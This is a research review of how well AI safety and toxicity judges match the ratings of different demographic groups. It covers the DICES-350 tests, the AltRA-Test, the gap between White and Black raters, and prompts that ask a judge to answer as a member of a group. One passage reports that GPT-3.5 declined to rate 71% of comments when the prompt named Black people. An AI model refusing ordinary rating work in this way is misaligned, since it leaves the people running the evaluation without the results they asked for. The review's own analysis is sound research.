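The researchers removed 11 of the 123 raters for extreme disagreement with the majority, leaving 112. GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence analysis of each conversation and then scored the last reply from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). Scores of 3 or more counted as unsafe, to match the raters' labels. Across the 350 conversations, GPT-4's labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of raters who said "unsafe". The median rater's correlation was 0.51, and GPT-4 did better than about 81% of individual raters. The averaged labels of three randomly chosen raters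 had a correlation of 0.72.

These figures are comparable because each measures how well a set of ratings tracks the average of the same pool. Given 0.51 for one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard formula for averaging noisy ratings, predicts 0.72 for three, which is what Movva and colleagues observed. By the same formula, about one and a half raters would match GPT-4's 0.59, so GPT-4 could reasonably have stood in for one rater but not for a panel of three.

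Most of the clear disagreements between GPT-4 and the panel fell into two categories:

- GPT-4 rated 27 conversations as safe that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot gave harmless-looking advice on a sensitive subject. One user admitted to an affair and the chatbot recommended honest communication, which 77% of raters called unsafe.
- GPT-4 rated 21 conversations as unsafe that most raters called safe. In 15 of them, the chatbot repeated a stereotype, such as praising Asian women as hard-working, or failed to object to a hateful remark.

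GPT-4 was therefore stricter than the panel about prejudice and more lenient about advice. This could reflect a difference in values or in instructions. The raters' full guidelines are not public, so the prompt for GPT-4 could only approximate them.

The researchers then compared ten groups, one for each combination of race and gender. For each, they measured the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the group's average rating, and ran a permutation test with 5,000 shuffles. All ten correlations fell within the range that random groups of the same size would produce. But the ranges were wide, such as 0.44 to 0.64 for Latinx women. GPT-4 could have matched some groups noticeably better than others without the test detecting it, and Movva and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too small to settle the question.

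Their data do show that raters in the same group differed a great deal in how closely GPT-4 matched them. The standard deviation of individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across the whole panel and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups. If race and gender largely determined how well GPT-4 matched a rater, the spread within groups would be consistently smaller than the spread overall.

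Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict, for each conversation, whether White raters or raters of another race would find it more unsafe. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the real gaps, perhaps partly because the gaps are noisy. With about 20 raters in a group, many of the differences on single conversations depend on who happened to be recruited, which no judge could predict.

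*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) does not fill this gap, because its benchmark has no new human ratings. Three models rated prompts taken from DICES or generated from DICES prompts, each accompanied by a demographic profile. The paper reports that GPT-4o's ratings were highly consistent and varied little with the profile. It presents this as robustness, but a judge that was insensitive to real differences between groups would produce the same result. The benchmark also has 43,050 items, which is the number of rows in DICES-350 (350 conversations times 123 raters), so many of them may be repeats of the same prompts.

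### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror published in 2025, gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the judge can acceptably replace a rater, which a correlation of 0.59 does not. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the test sets aside one rater at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining raters at least as well as that person does. It allows the judge a margin of 0.10 if the raters are crowd workers and up to 0.20 if they are experts. The judge passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the raters.

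That test needs the same raters to label every item, which many datasets don't have. Omar and colleagues' 2026 successor, AltRA-Test, avoids the requirement by treating the ratings of each item as a pool to draw from. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed.
2. For each item, draw three human ratings at random.
3. Make a second version of this panel in which the judge's rating replaces one of the three.
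4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels, and subtract the first from the second.
5. Add a margin equal to 10% of human disagreement, where disagreement means 1 minus the human alpha.
6. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It assumes that the judge lowers agreement by more than the margin, and the judge passes only if the data strongly contradict this. In DICES-350 the human alpha is about 0.20, so disagreement is 0.80 and the margin is 0.08. To pass, the judge must therefore keep alpha reliably above 0.12 when it replaces one rater in three.

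Some evidence suggests that the test works when items have a right answer. Omar and colleagues tried it on a set of photographs with known labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

When raters belong to groups with different views, a judge can pass on the whole pool while ignoring a minority completely. In the simulated pools mentioned earlier, judges that followed the larger group had an advantage, even over more accurate ones. They could pass with somewhat more errors than the raters made, while a judge that followed a heavily outnumbered group usually failed even with fewer errors. This advantage disappeared as the two groups approached equal size.

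For this reason, Omar and colleagues also recommend a group-wise version of the test for anyone who wants a judge to represent each group. It runs the same test on panels drawn from one group at a time, and developers can require a judge to pass the test for every group.

### Group-wise results on DICES-350

The researchers ran 11 language models on DICES-350, using the prompting method that worked best for each. Four passed with the whole pool of raters: Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, and the much larger Gemini-3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers then tested these four in 13 overlapping groups of raters defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

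Omar and colleagues interpret this as a misalignment with Latinx raters that the pooled test hid by averaging across groups. That may be right, but the test compares a judge with a group's own level of agreement. Latinx raters agree with one another more than any other group does, so the judge faces the highest threshold with them.

It is possible to work out roughly how much higher. A panel of three contains three pairs of raters, and adding the judge changes two of them. Call the raters' alpha with one another *a*, and the judge's chance-corrected agreement with them *j*. If the judge uses each label as often as the raters do, the alpha of the mixed panel is (*a* + 2*j*) / 3, as a formula in the paper's appendix implies. Setting the loss equal to the margin gives the minimum for *j*:

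*j* = *a* − 0.15 × (1 − *a*)

Here is what that means for each racial group:

| Raters | Number | Human alpha | Minimum judge–rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Asian | 26 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Whole pool | 123 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

A judge must score somewhat above this threshold to rule out chance. Even so, it can pass among White raters with little more than random agreement, but to pass among Latinx raters it needs more than half the agreement those raters have with one another.

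So a judge could agree equally well with every group and still fail only among Latinx raters. The published figures suggest that something like this may have happened. With a step-by-step prompt, which may not have been their best, both GPT-5.6 models produced a mixed-panel alpha of 0.16 on the whole pool. By the formula above, their agreement with the average rater was about 0.14, almost exactly the Latinx minimum. Gemma-3-12B's mixed-panel alpha was 0.22, which implies agreement of about 0.23, comfortably above the minimum for every racial group. Omar and colleagues report that the three failing judges fell only slightly short.

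The Latinx result is still informative. Latinx raters seem to share more of a common view of these conversations than other groups do, and three of the four judges captured too little of that view to pass. But the test didn't measure whether the judges agree less with Latinx raters than with White ones.

Careless raters are another possible confounder. Omar and colleagues kept all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. The counts before and after removal show that none of those 19 were Latinx. Careless ratings could have lowered agreement in the other groups and made them easier to pass. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Latinx raters still had the highest alpha of any racial group after the removals (0.215, compared with 0.145 to 0.193 for the others).

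Some failures are also likely because there were so many tests. A judge with a 95% chance of passing in each of 13 independent groups would have about a 51% chance of passing in all of them. The DICES groups overlap, so the true figure is probably higher, but one narrow failure is still weak evidence. But letting each judge use its best prompt makes passing more likely, because it gives every judge several chances.

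### Low agreement between raters

The biggest problem with using DICES-350 to test judges is that its raters barely agree. Omar and colleagues advise against applying their test where agreement among human raters (alpha) is below 0.2, because the test's margin grows as agreement falls. In their simulations, a judge that gave random labels began to pass once alpha dropped below 0.1. The whole DICES-350 pool is at the recommended minimum, and eight of the 13 groups are below it, including women, Asian raters and White raters.

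Given how often DICES-350 raters used each label, an alpha of 0.20 means that two of them chosen at random would give the same label about 58% of the time, compared with 47% by chance. Agreement this low seems to be common when diverse panels judge safety. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected almost 32,000 responses about AI-generated images from 30 demographic groups, reports an overall reliability of 0.24.

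Low agreement among raters limits what any comparison with a judge can show. If raters disagree because they hold different views, no single label can satisfy them all, and passing mostly shows that the judge disagrees with raters about as much as they disagree with each other. If they disagree because of mistakes or vague questions, better instructions might change which judges pass.

### How many raters and items a group-wise test needs

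Having enough items is the easier requirement to meet. In simulations, a judge that was more accurate than the raters passed AltRA-Test 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. DICES-350 has enough conversations by this standard.

The group-wise version needs at least three ratings of each item from every group. Covering the five racial groups in DICES would take 15 ratings per item, or 1,500 for a test set of 100 items. Datasets with the usual three to five ratings per item have too few, even if they record who the raters were.

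Three people per group would be enough to run AltRA-Test, but not enough to learn much about the group. The test resamples items and then draws from each item's existing ratings, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a different set of Latinx raters would have held different views. A pass or fail on DICES-350 is therefore some evidence of how the judge would do on new conversations with the same 22 Latinx raters, but much weaker evidence of how it would do with other Latinx Americans. The smallest of the 13 groups, people whose education fell under "other", had only seven members.

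The permutation test that Movva and colleagues used reflects this uncertainty and gives a rough idea of how many people would be enough. With about 12 Latinx women, chance could move the group's correlation with GPT-4 by 0.10 in either direction. Halving that range would take about four times as many people, or nearly 50, because such ranges usually shrink with the square root of the group's size. Even then, the test would detect a true gap of 0.05 only about half the time. A panel with 50 people in each of the ten combinations of race and gender would need 500 raters, about four times as many as were recruited for DICES-350.

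## Which raters a judge matches when told nothing about them

AI judges that are told nothing about the raters tend to match White raters' judgments of offensive text somewhat better than Black raters'. This is the most repeatable finding about such judges, but the gap is easy to overstate. Many datasets have several White raters and only about one Black rater per text, which can make a judge look closer to White raters than it is. Differences by gender, education and age change direction from one dataset or task to another.

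### The datasets behind the question

Santy and colleagues offered a general way to measure whose views a dataset or model reflects, and applied it to detecting hate speech and judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable. On both tasks, agreement with the datasets and models was lowest for non-binary people and non-native English speakers. The two later studies that examined groups most closely had too few ratings from non-binary people to include them, so neither can be used to check the result for that group.

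The hate speech part of their data has since become a test set for other researchers. It contains 299 posts with about 15 ratings each, from 412 raters.

POPQUORN, the dataset behind *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, has become the dataset most often used to look for differences between groups of raters. Its raters came from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, and roughly match the US adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. In two of its tasks, they rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails from 1 to 5.

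In early tests on POPQUORN, most language models matched White raters more closely than Black raters. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2025) found that most models were closer to White raters than to Asian or Black raters on both tasks. The only gender difference it found was that models were slightly closer to women than to men on politeness. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2025) found that two proprietary models were furthest from Black raters and did not lean towards either gender.

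### Comparing whole distributions

The largest test so far is *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), which ran 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on the two POPQUORN tasks and a third in which raters scored how intimate a tweet was. The ratings came from 971 people, in a dataset that Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compiled for *Beyond Demographics*.

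Eleven of the models were base models, which are trained only to continue text. The other 12 were instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to follow requests. Developers normally use instruction-tuned models as judges, so the results for those 12 matter more in practice.

The researchers didn't ask each model for a single rating. They read off the probability it gave to each of the five options, and compared these probabilities with the share of a group's raters who chose each option. The score is

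s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1),

where K is the number of options (here 5) and EMD is the earth mover's distance. To picture the distance, treat the model's probabilities as piles of earth on the five options. EMD is the least work needed to reshape them into the group's piles, counting the amount of earth moved times the number of steps it moves. The most it can be is 4, when the model puts everything at one end of the scale and the group puts everything at the other. A score of 1 is therefore a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible.

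One of the examples in the paper is a Reddit comment, with some swearing, that hopes courts will strike down laws restricting what women can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it:

| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama 70B, unprompted | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

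To get the distance by hand, add up each row from the left and compare the running totals after options 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model's totals are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99. The men's are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1, and the women's are 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75. Adding the differences, without their signs, gives:

- Men: 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97, so s = 1 − 0.97/4 ≈ 0.76
- Women: 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.28 + 0.24 = 1.45, so s = 1 − 1.45/4 ≈ 0.64

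The men and women have the same average rating, 2.5, so a comparison of averages would have shown no difference between them. (The model's average is about 3.5, which is harsher than both.)

These scores need careful interpretation because they also depend on how much the raters disagree with one another. The four women in this example disagreed much more than the four men, so a judge that puts all its probability on one option can score at most 0.625 with the women, compared with 0.875 with the men. Llama scored close to this limit with the women and well below it with the men. Its lower score with the women therefore reflects their disagreement more than any leaning towards the men.

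### The default profile

On average across the three tasks, the unprompted models came closest to White, college-educated raters. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Multiplying by 4 turns these gaps back into distances, equivalent to moving about 36% and 19% of the ratings by one step. Gender gaps averaged less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, and most instruction-tuned models to the youngest.

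Much of the gap for base models is an artefact of how many people rated each text. Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five options, and such a prediction scores better when a group's ratings are also spread out. Suppose two groups have identical views, spread evenly over the scale. If five raters from one group use each option once, a prediction that gives every option equal probability scores 1.0 with them. If the other group supplies only one rater per text, the same prediction scores 0.6 on average. The prediction looks much closer to the group with more raters per text, even though it contains no information about either group.

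Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by recalculating the gaps 20 times, each time keeping one randomly chosen rating from each group on each text. For base models, the gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. For instruction-tuned models, they also shrank, but every model remained closer to White raters than to Black raters. They therefore keep their conclusion about the ordering but don't interpret the size of the gaps, so the 0.047 is best treated as an overestimate by an unknown amount.

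A second check ignored the spread of the predictions and compared only the model's most likely option with the group's most common rating. The racial gaps for instruction-tuned models also remained in this check, and mostly grew. But it doesn't correct for uneven numbers of raters, and the most common answer among six people is easier to predict than one person's answer, so the check with one rating per group is better evidence.

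The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for the 12 instruction-tuned models:

| Task | Models closer to White than to Black raters | Closest education group |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 12 | College degree, in all 12 |
| Intimacy | 12 | Evenly split |
| Offensiveness | 9 | High school or below, in 9 |

The racial gap is smallest on offensiveness, the task people worry about most, where it averages 0.023. On that task, judges match raters without a college education more closely, which is the reverse of the headline result, so a toxicity judge probably won't favour graduates' views.

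Larger instruction-tuned models matched raters better overall, with a correlation of 0.85 between the score and the logarithm of model size. Larger models read the texts better, which raises the score with every group but doesn't necessarily close the gaps between groups. Naming the group in the prompt doesn't reliably help either, since it moved instruction-tuned models further from Black raters on average.

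### Small leanings that change direction

A separate analysis of four datasets, using GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model, reached a more reassuring conclusion. It recorded whether the model's label exactly matched each rater's label, rather than comparing distributions, then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a match varied with the rater's gender, race and education. The regression controlled for the wording of the prompt and how much raters disagreed about the text. Each rater characteristic had only two categories, such as White and not White.

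The table shows which raters the models matched better. Not every result was statistically significant for every model, especially on politeness.

| Dataset | Gender | Race | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality, toxicity | Not men | Not White | No degree |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | Not men (GPT-4o mini only) | White | No degree |
| POPQUORN, politeness | Not men | White | Degree |
| Wikipedia comments, toxicity | Men | – | No clear difference |

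All the leanings were small. Expressed as probabilities, they ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 appears to mean no difference. If a judge matches one group's ratings 60% of the time, that range would mean it matches the other group's about 56% to 65% of the time.

The results for education agree with those of Occhipinti and colleagues, including the reversal between politeness and offensiveness. The two studies used different models and measures, so the reversal probably doesn't come from either study's choice of them. But both used POPQUORN's raters, and the reversal might not appear with other raters.

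Different models usually leaned the same way on the same dataset. The analysis takes this as a sign that the leanings come from the texts, the task or the rater pool, not from the models. That is plausible, but language models learn from similar text, so they could instead share a bias that shows up on Reddit comments and not on Wikipedia discussions.

### Five datasets and a consistent racial gap

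In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. They combined about 220,000 ratings from five datasets of offensive or hateful language and ran GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the small open model Solar on all of them. The models answered the same question as the raters and had to give a short reason for each answer.

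The researchers averaged each group's ratings of each text and correlated these averages with the model's ratings. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini. The last two columns are estimates of how many ratings each text has from each group, based on the size and make-up of the datasets.

| Dataset | Black raters | White raters | Gap | Black ratings per text | White ratings per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
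| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

All three models' ratings correlated more strongly with White raters' than with Black raters' in all five datasets. No other difference was as consistent. The models matched women better in four datasets and men better in the fifth. GPT-4o mini and Gemini matched Hispanic raters slightly better than White raters in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but worse in the other two datasets that had enough Hispanic raters to test. Three more models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed the same gap between White and Black raters on the two datasets the researchers tested them on.

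### How much of the gap comes from the number of raters

The gap is largest in the two datasets with the most White ratings per text, so it may partly reflect uneven numbers of ratings. Because averaging reduces noise, any judge will correlate more strongly with an average of six or nine ratings than with a single one. Alipour and colleagues tested whether the gaps could be due to chance, but those tests don't rule out this effect.

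The Annotators with Attitudes data, from the second study by Sap and colleagues, include four White and two Black raters per post, and it is possible to correct roughly for this difference. Hu and Collier traced 57% of the variance to differences between those posts, so 0.57 can serve as an estimate of the correlation between any two raters of the same post. If a judge matched individual Black and White raters equally well and had a correlation of 0.72 with the Black average, its correlation with the White average would be about 0.78. GPT-4o mini's actual correlation with the White average is 0.80, so the number of raters seems to explain about two-thirds of the gap. By the same calculation, it explains nearly all of the gap for Gemini.

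Replacing averages with majority labels also changes the results. The gap on POPQUORN falls from 0.25 to 0.13 for GPT-4o mini, and Gemini is slightly closer to Black raters (0.85) than to White raters (0.84) on Annotators with Attitudes. This would be expected if part of the original gap came from the precision of the White average, because a majority label discards some of that precision.

The number of raters per text probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Black and White raters. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, most texts with a Black rater have only one, while White raters average about two per text. If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their ratings would raise a correlation of 0.45 to only about 0.52, which is still below the 0.59 for White raters. However, only about 4% of the rater pool was Black, and almost none of the Black raters were men, so the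 rest of the gap could reflect the habits of a few people.

The number of raters may also explain the clearest contradiction between the studies. On the NLPositionality data, the four-dataset analysis found that models were less likely to agree with White raters, while Alipour and colleagues found the highest correlation with White raters. Both tested GPT-4o mini. The choice of categories explains part of the contradiction. The raters in this pool who are not White are mostly Asian, and GPT-4o mini's correlation with Asian raters was 0.65, almost the same as with White raters. Combining Asian and Black raters in one category therefore hides the low correlation with Black raters (0.41).

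Averaging probably explains the rest. The White figure is based on about nine ratings per post and the Asian figure on about three. If any two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.4, GPT-4o mini's correlation would be about 0.45 with a single White rater and about 0.50 with a single Asian rater. The order stays the same for any assumed value from 0.3 to 0.6. So the model could agree less with the typical White rater and still correlate most strongly with the White average, and both studies could be right about what they measured.

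### What predicts a match

Alipour and colleagues also ran a regression on individual ratings, which avoids the problem with averages. The models matched about 60% of ratings exactly. For GPT-4o mini, the estimated effect of a rater being Black instead of White is equivalent to a drop from 60% to about 58%. By this measure, the gap is larger for Asian raters, equivalent to a drop to about 56%. However, about 91% of the ratings came from Measuring Hate Speech and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, so the result is weak evidence about the other three datasets.

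Gender, race and the choice of dataset together explained very little about which ratings GPT-4o mini matched (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). Adding the following confounders, along with the rating itself, raised this to 0.213:

- Item difficulty, measured by how evenly raters spread their labels over the options. Models matched fewer ratings on disputed texts.
- Rater sensitivity, or how offensive a rater found a text compared with the text's other raters. Models matched sensitive raters more often.
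- Within-group agreement, or how close a rater's score was to the average for their gender or race. Models matched typical members of a group more often.

The gap between Black and White raters grew for GPT-4o mini and Solar, but for Gemini it shrank and was no longer significant. The growth may be partly an artefact. If the group average includes the rater's own score, as the paper's description implies, a text's only Black rater agrees perfectly with their group by definition. The regression would treat that person as a very typical group member, predict a high chance that the judge matches them, and attribute any shortfall to race.

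Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* that demographics explained a similarly small share of the variance, about 8%, in sexism labels for English and Spanish tweets.

### Does item disagreement explain away the group gaps?

The four-dataset analysis found that disagreement among raters was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model matched a rating. Raters can disagree because a text is hard to judge or because groups hold different views, so this result doesn't show that group differences are unimportant.

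In an invented set of 100 texts rated by two groups of equal size, all raters agree on 90 texts, and the judge matches them. On the other 10, the two groups give opposite ratings, and the judge always matches group A. The judge's match rate is 100% on the agreed texts and 50% on the disputed ones, a difference of 50 points. Across all 100 texts, its match rate is 100% with group A and 90% with group B, a difference of 10 points. Item disagreement therefore looks like a much stronger predictor than group membership, although every disagreement is between the two groups.

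Controlling for how much raters disagree about each text removes the false gap that arises when one group happens to rate more of the disputed texts. If both groups rated the same texts, the control has little to correct, because the level of disagreement is the same for both. This is probably why the four-dataset analysis got nearly the same demographic results without the control.

In the invented example, the judge never matches group B on the disputed texts, which may matter most for a toxicity filter. None of these studies reports group gaps separately for disputed texts.

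### Which findings hold across the studies

All three studies find that models match White raters better on POPQUORN, whether they compare distributions, correlations or individual labels. The comparison group varies, because the four-dataset analysis combined all non-White raters into one group. Beyond POPQUORN, the evidence for a gap between Black and White raters comes mainly from Alipour and colleagues' correlations and from the intimacy ratings in Occhipinti and colleagues' study. Uneven numbers of raters inflate the correlations.

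None of the studies finds that judges consistently match one gender's ratings more closely. The studies also don't support a general leaning towards college-educated raters, because both studies that tested education found the opposite for offensiveness. Alipour and colleagues didn't test education.

The models in all three studies are well behind today's best, and a better judge might have smaller or different gaps between groups. A new test would be more convincing if every text had the same number of ratings from each group. Movva and colleagues' test on DICES-350 comes closest to this so far. It found no clear gaps between groups but had too few raters to rule out moderate ones.

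## Asking a judge to answer as a member of a group

AI judges that aren't told whose view to take tend to match White raters better than Black raters. A profile prompt is meant to correct this by stating a rater's gender, race, age, education or party before the text. Profile prompts are easy to write and require no new ratings, but they don't work reliably, and on offensive language they can make a judge match the named group less well. Methods that learn from real people's ratings predict those people better, but they need far more data.

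### Gains for some groups and losses for others

In the second half of their study, Occhipinti and colleagues gave the same 23 models profiles such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White". Each profile stated one or two of four characteristics: gender, age, race and education. The researchers compared each model's predicted ratings with the named group's real ratings, with and without the profile. They used the same similarity score as before, where 1 is a perfect match, so a higher score with the profile means that it brought the judge closer to the group.

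Giving a model a profile can create a gap between groups whose average ratings are the same, as happened with the Reddit comment about laws restricting women's bodies. Men and women both rated it 2.5 out of 5 on average, and Llama 70B without a profile was about a point harsher. When told it was a man, the model gave almost exactly 2.5, and its score with men rose from 0.76 to 0.91. When told it was a woman, it gave 1.2, and its score with women barely rose, from 0.64 to 0.67.

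Across all three tasks, profiles helped 10 of the 11 base models, with an average gain of 0.014. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, profiles helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two, for an average effect close to zero. Larger models were no better at using profiles than smaller ones.

That average combines opposite effects on different groups. For instruction-tuned models, profiles improved the match with White raters, men, and raters with a high school education or a college degree. They worsened the match with Black raters, Asian raters, women, and raters with graduate degrees. The gains were tiny (0.009 for White men, for example), while the loss for Black raters was 0.033.

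Most of the harm came from the offensiveness task, where the score fell by:

- 0.035 for women, and by the same amount for Asian raters
- 0.074 for Black raters
- 0.087 for Black women, the largest effect in the study.

A loss of 0.087 is like moving about 35% of the predicted ratings one step further from Black women's real ratings. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.051 to 0.132), but it is clearly a loss. No minority group had a loss on politeness.

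The finding that profiles hurt Black raters is stronger than the finding that they help majority groups, because only the gains depend on how the profile is worded. In a repeat of the test that used an interview format, where the model appears to describe itself before answering, instruction-tuned models did worse with a profile than without one for every group, including White raters and men. The average score fell by a further 0.020, but the score for Black raters fell by only a further 0.008, so the new wording hurt most other groups more.

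### Why the match gets worse

A profile that worked perfectly would change the judge's average rating by as much as the group's average differs from the average of all raters. The table compares these two differences for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1 where one step on the original five-point scale is 0.25.

| Profile | Group's real difference from the overall mean | Shift in instruction-tuned judges | Shift in base models |
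|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Black man | +0.061 | +0.063 | −0.011 |
| Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 | +0.011 |

Black raters did find the comments more offensive than average, but the Black profile exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost identical to the overall mean, yet the profile for women still raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles trigger a stereotype of the group. The result for women is the best evidence for this, because there was almost no real difference to exaggerate. The last two rows also support this conclusion. Black men and Black women differed from the overall mean by the same amount, but the profile for Black women changed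 the judges' ratings much more.

But exaggeration can't be the whole explanation. If a judge started at the overall mean, adding a profile would change its error for Black raters from 0.052 too low to 0.028 too high, which is a smaller error. The profile for Black men shifted judges by almost exactly the right amount, yet the judges still matched Black men less closely than they did without it.

The judges' starting point probably matters more. If an instruction-tuned judge already rates comments at least as harshly as people do, raising its ratings moves them further from people's. Consistent with this, the more a profile raised a judge's offensiveness ratings, the more its score fell (a correlation of −0.93). A profile could also shift the average rating by the right amount but raise ratings on the wrong comments.

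On politeness, the same process improved the judges' match with human raters. Unprompted judges rated emails far less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58. Profiles tended to raise the judges' ratings, which improved the match even when the group differed from the average in the opposite direction. For example, Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but the Asian profile made judges rate them as more polite. Only 5 of the 11 profiles tested moved judges in the direction in which the group differed from the average.

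The gains for base models on offensiveness probably have a similar cause. Those models started out too harsh, and nearly every profile made them more lenient. Their improvement is therefore weak evidence that they know more about the groups than instruction-tuned models do. A good test would be to give each judge the wrong group's profile. If the match improved just as much, the profile would be correcting a general error rather than conveying the group's view.

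### Other tests of profile prompts

An earlier test on some of the same ratings found a similar racial pattern. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* asked nine models questions such as how offensive a White person would find a text. On offensiveness, naming White people reduced the error for eight of the nine models. Naming Black people reduced it for three, increased it for the three newest and had no clear effect on the others. For two of the newest models, the error grew by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

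Refusals make some of the apparent successes hard to trust. GPT-3.5 showed the largest improvement for Black raters, but it gave no valid rating for 71% of the comments when the prompt named Black people, compared with 1% when the prompt named no group. The improvement was therefore measured only on the remaining 29%, which may be milder than the comments it didn't rate. GPT-4 always answered, but naming Black people made no clear difference to its offensiveness ratings and made its politeness ratings worse, while naming Asian people improved both.

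Hu and Collier got a more favourable result. They gave six models detailed profiles of individual raters, which for some datasets included attitudes and habits as well as demographics. Averaged across the models, the profiles modestly improved at least one measure on each of four datasets, but these averages depend heavily on the weaker models. On the data from *Annotators with Attitudes*, the average error fell by 0.14 points, and more than 90% of that drop came from one base model, Llama-2-70b. GPT-4 was the most accurate model overall, and profiles slightly increased its error on three of the datasets.

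The improvement was more widespread on a large toxicity dataset with especially detailed profiles, where five of the six models improved and the average error fell by 0.22 points. But the models' predictions explained no more of the variance in ratings than before. Like a correlation, that measure ignores overall harshness, so the profiles seem to have corrected the general level of the ratings without helping the models tell one rater from another. Much the same happened with politeness in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues.

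Profiles helped most on texts where raters disagreed often but only slightly. They could move a prediction from 3 to 4, for instance, but were less useful when raters were at opposite ends of the scale.

A profile can also help only so much, because raters' recorded characteristics explain little of the variance in their ratings. Hu and Collier tested this limit with questions from an American election survey, where party and attitudes predict some answers very well. One of the best models captured about 81% of the variance that a simple regression on the same characteristics could explain. When the regression explained less than 10%, as it did for nine of the ten rating datasets in the study, profiles were nearly useless. So the models can use an informative profile, but profiles usually contain little information about how a person will rate toxicity or politeness.

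*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models on seven datasets and reported that profiles raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Profiles mostly helped with toxicity and sentiment, but made the two best models less accurate at identifying an author's stance on an issue. They also changed many answers, including more than 80% of one small model's answers on one dataset, but changing more answers didn't make a model more accurate.

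These gains are weak evidence that the models reproduced the views of the people described. For five of the datasets, the researchers didn't know who the raters were, so they used profiles of raters from another dataset. Accuracy still rose on some of the five. Voting may explain part of the gains, since it can improve accuracy by itself. With profiles, the researchers asked each model about a text five times and took a majority vote, while without profiles they asked once.

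On the two datasets with real profiles, giving the two best models a rater's profile made their predictions of that rater's labels 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate, but more than half of the predictions were still wrong. Rewording the instruction while keeping its meaning changed up to 35% of one model's answers, so Beck and colleagues recommend testing several wordings before drawing conclusions. They also suggest using profiles to flag texts that people are likely to disagree about, which requires less precision than reproducing a group's ratings.

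A profile prompt can improve a judge's ratings without making the judge represent the group any better. A developer can find out what the prompt does only by comparing the judge's ratings with those of real members of the group, and a developer who has those members' ratings can use them in better ways than testing a prompt.

### Learning from a rater's own labels

One alternative is to train a model to predict what particular people will say. Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including the chatbot safety ratings in DICES-350. They compared four inputs: the text alone, the text with the rater's demographics, the text with an ID number for the rater, and the text with both. The ID number contains no information about the person, but the model can use it to learn that person's habits from their earlier labels.

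On new texts rated by familiar raters, demographics improved the predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no real difference. The ID number also helped the model predict the spread of ratings on disputed texts.

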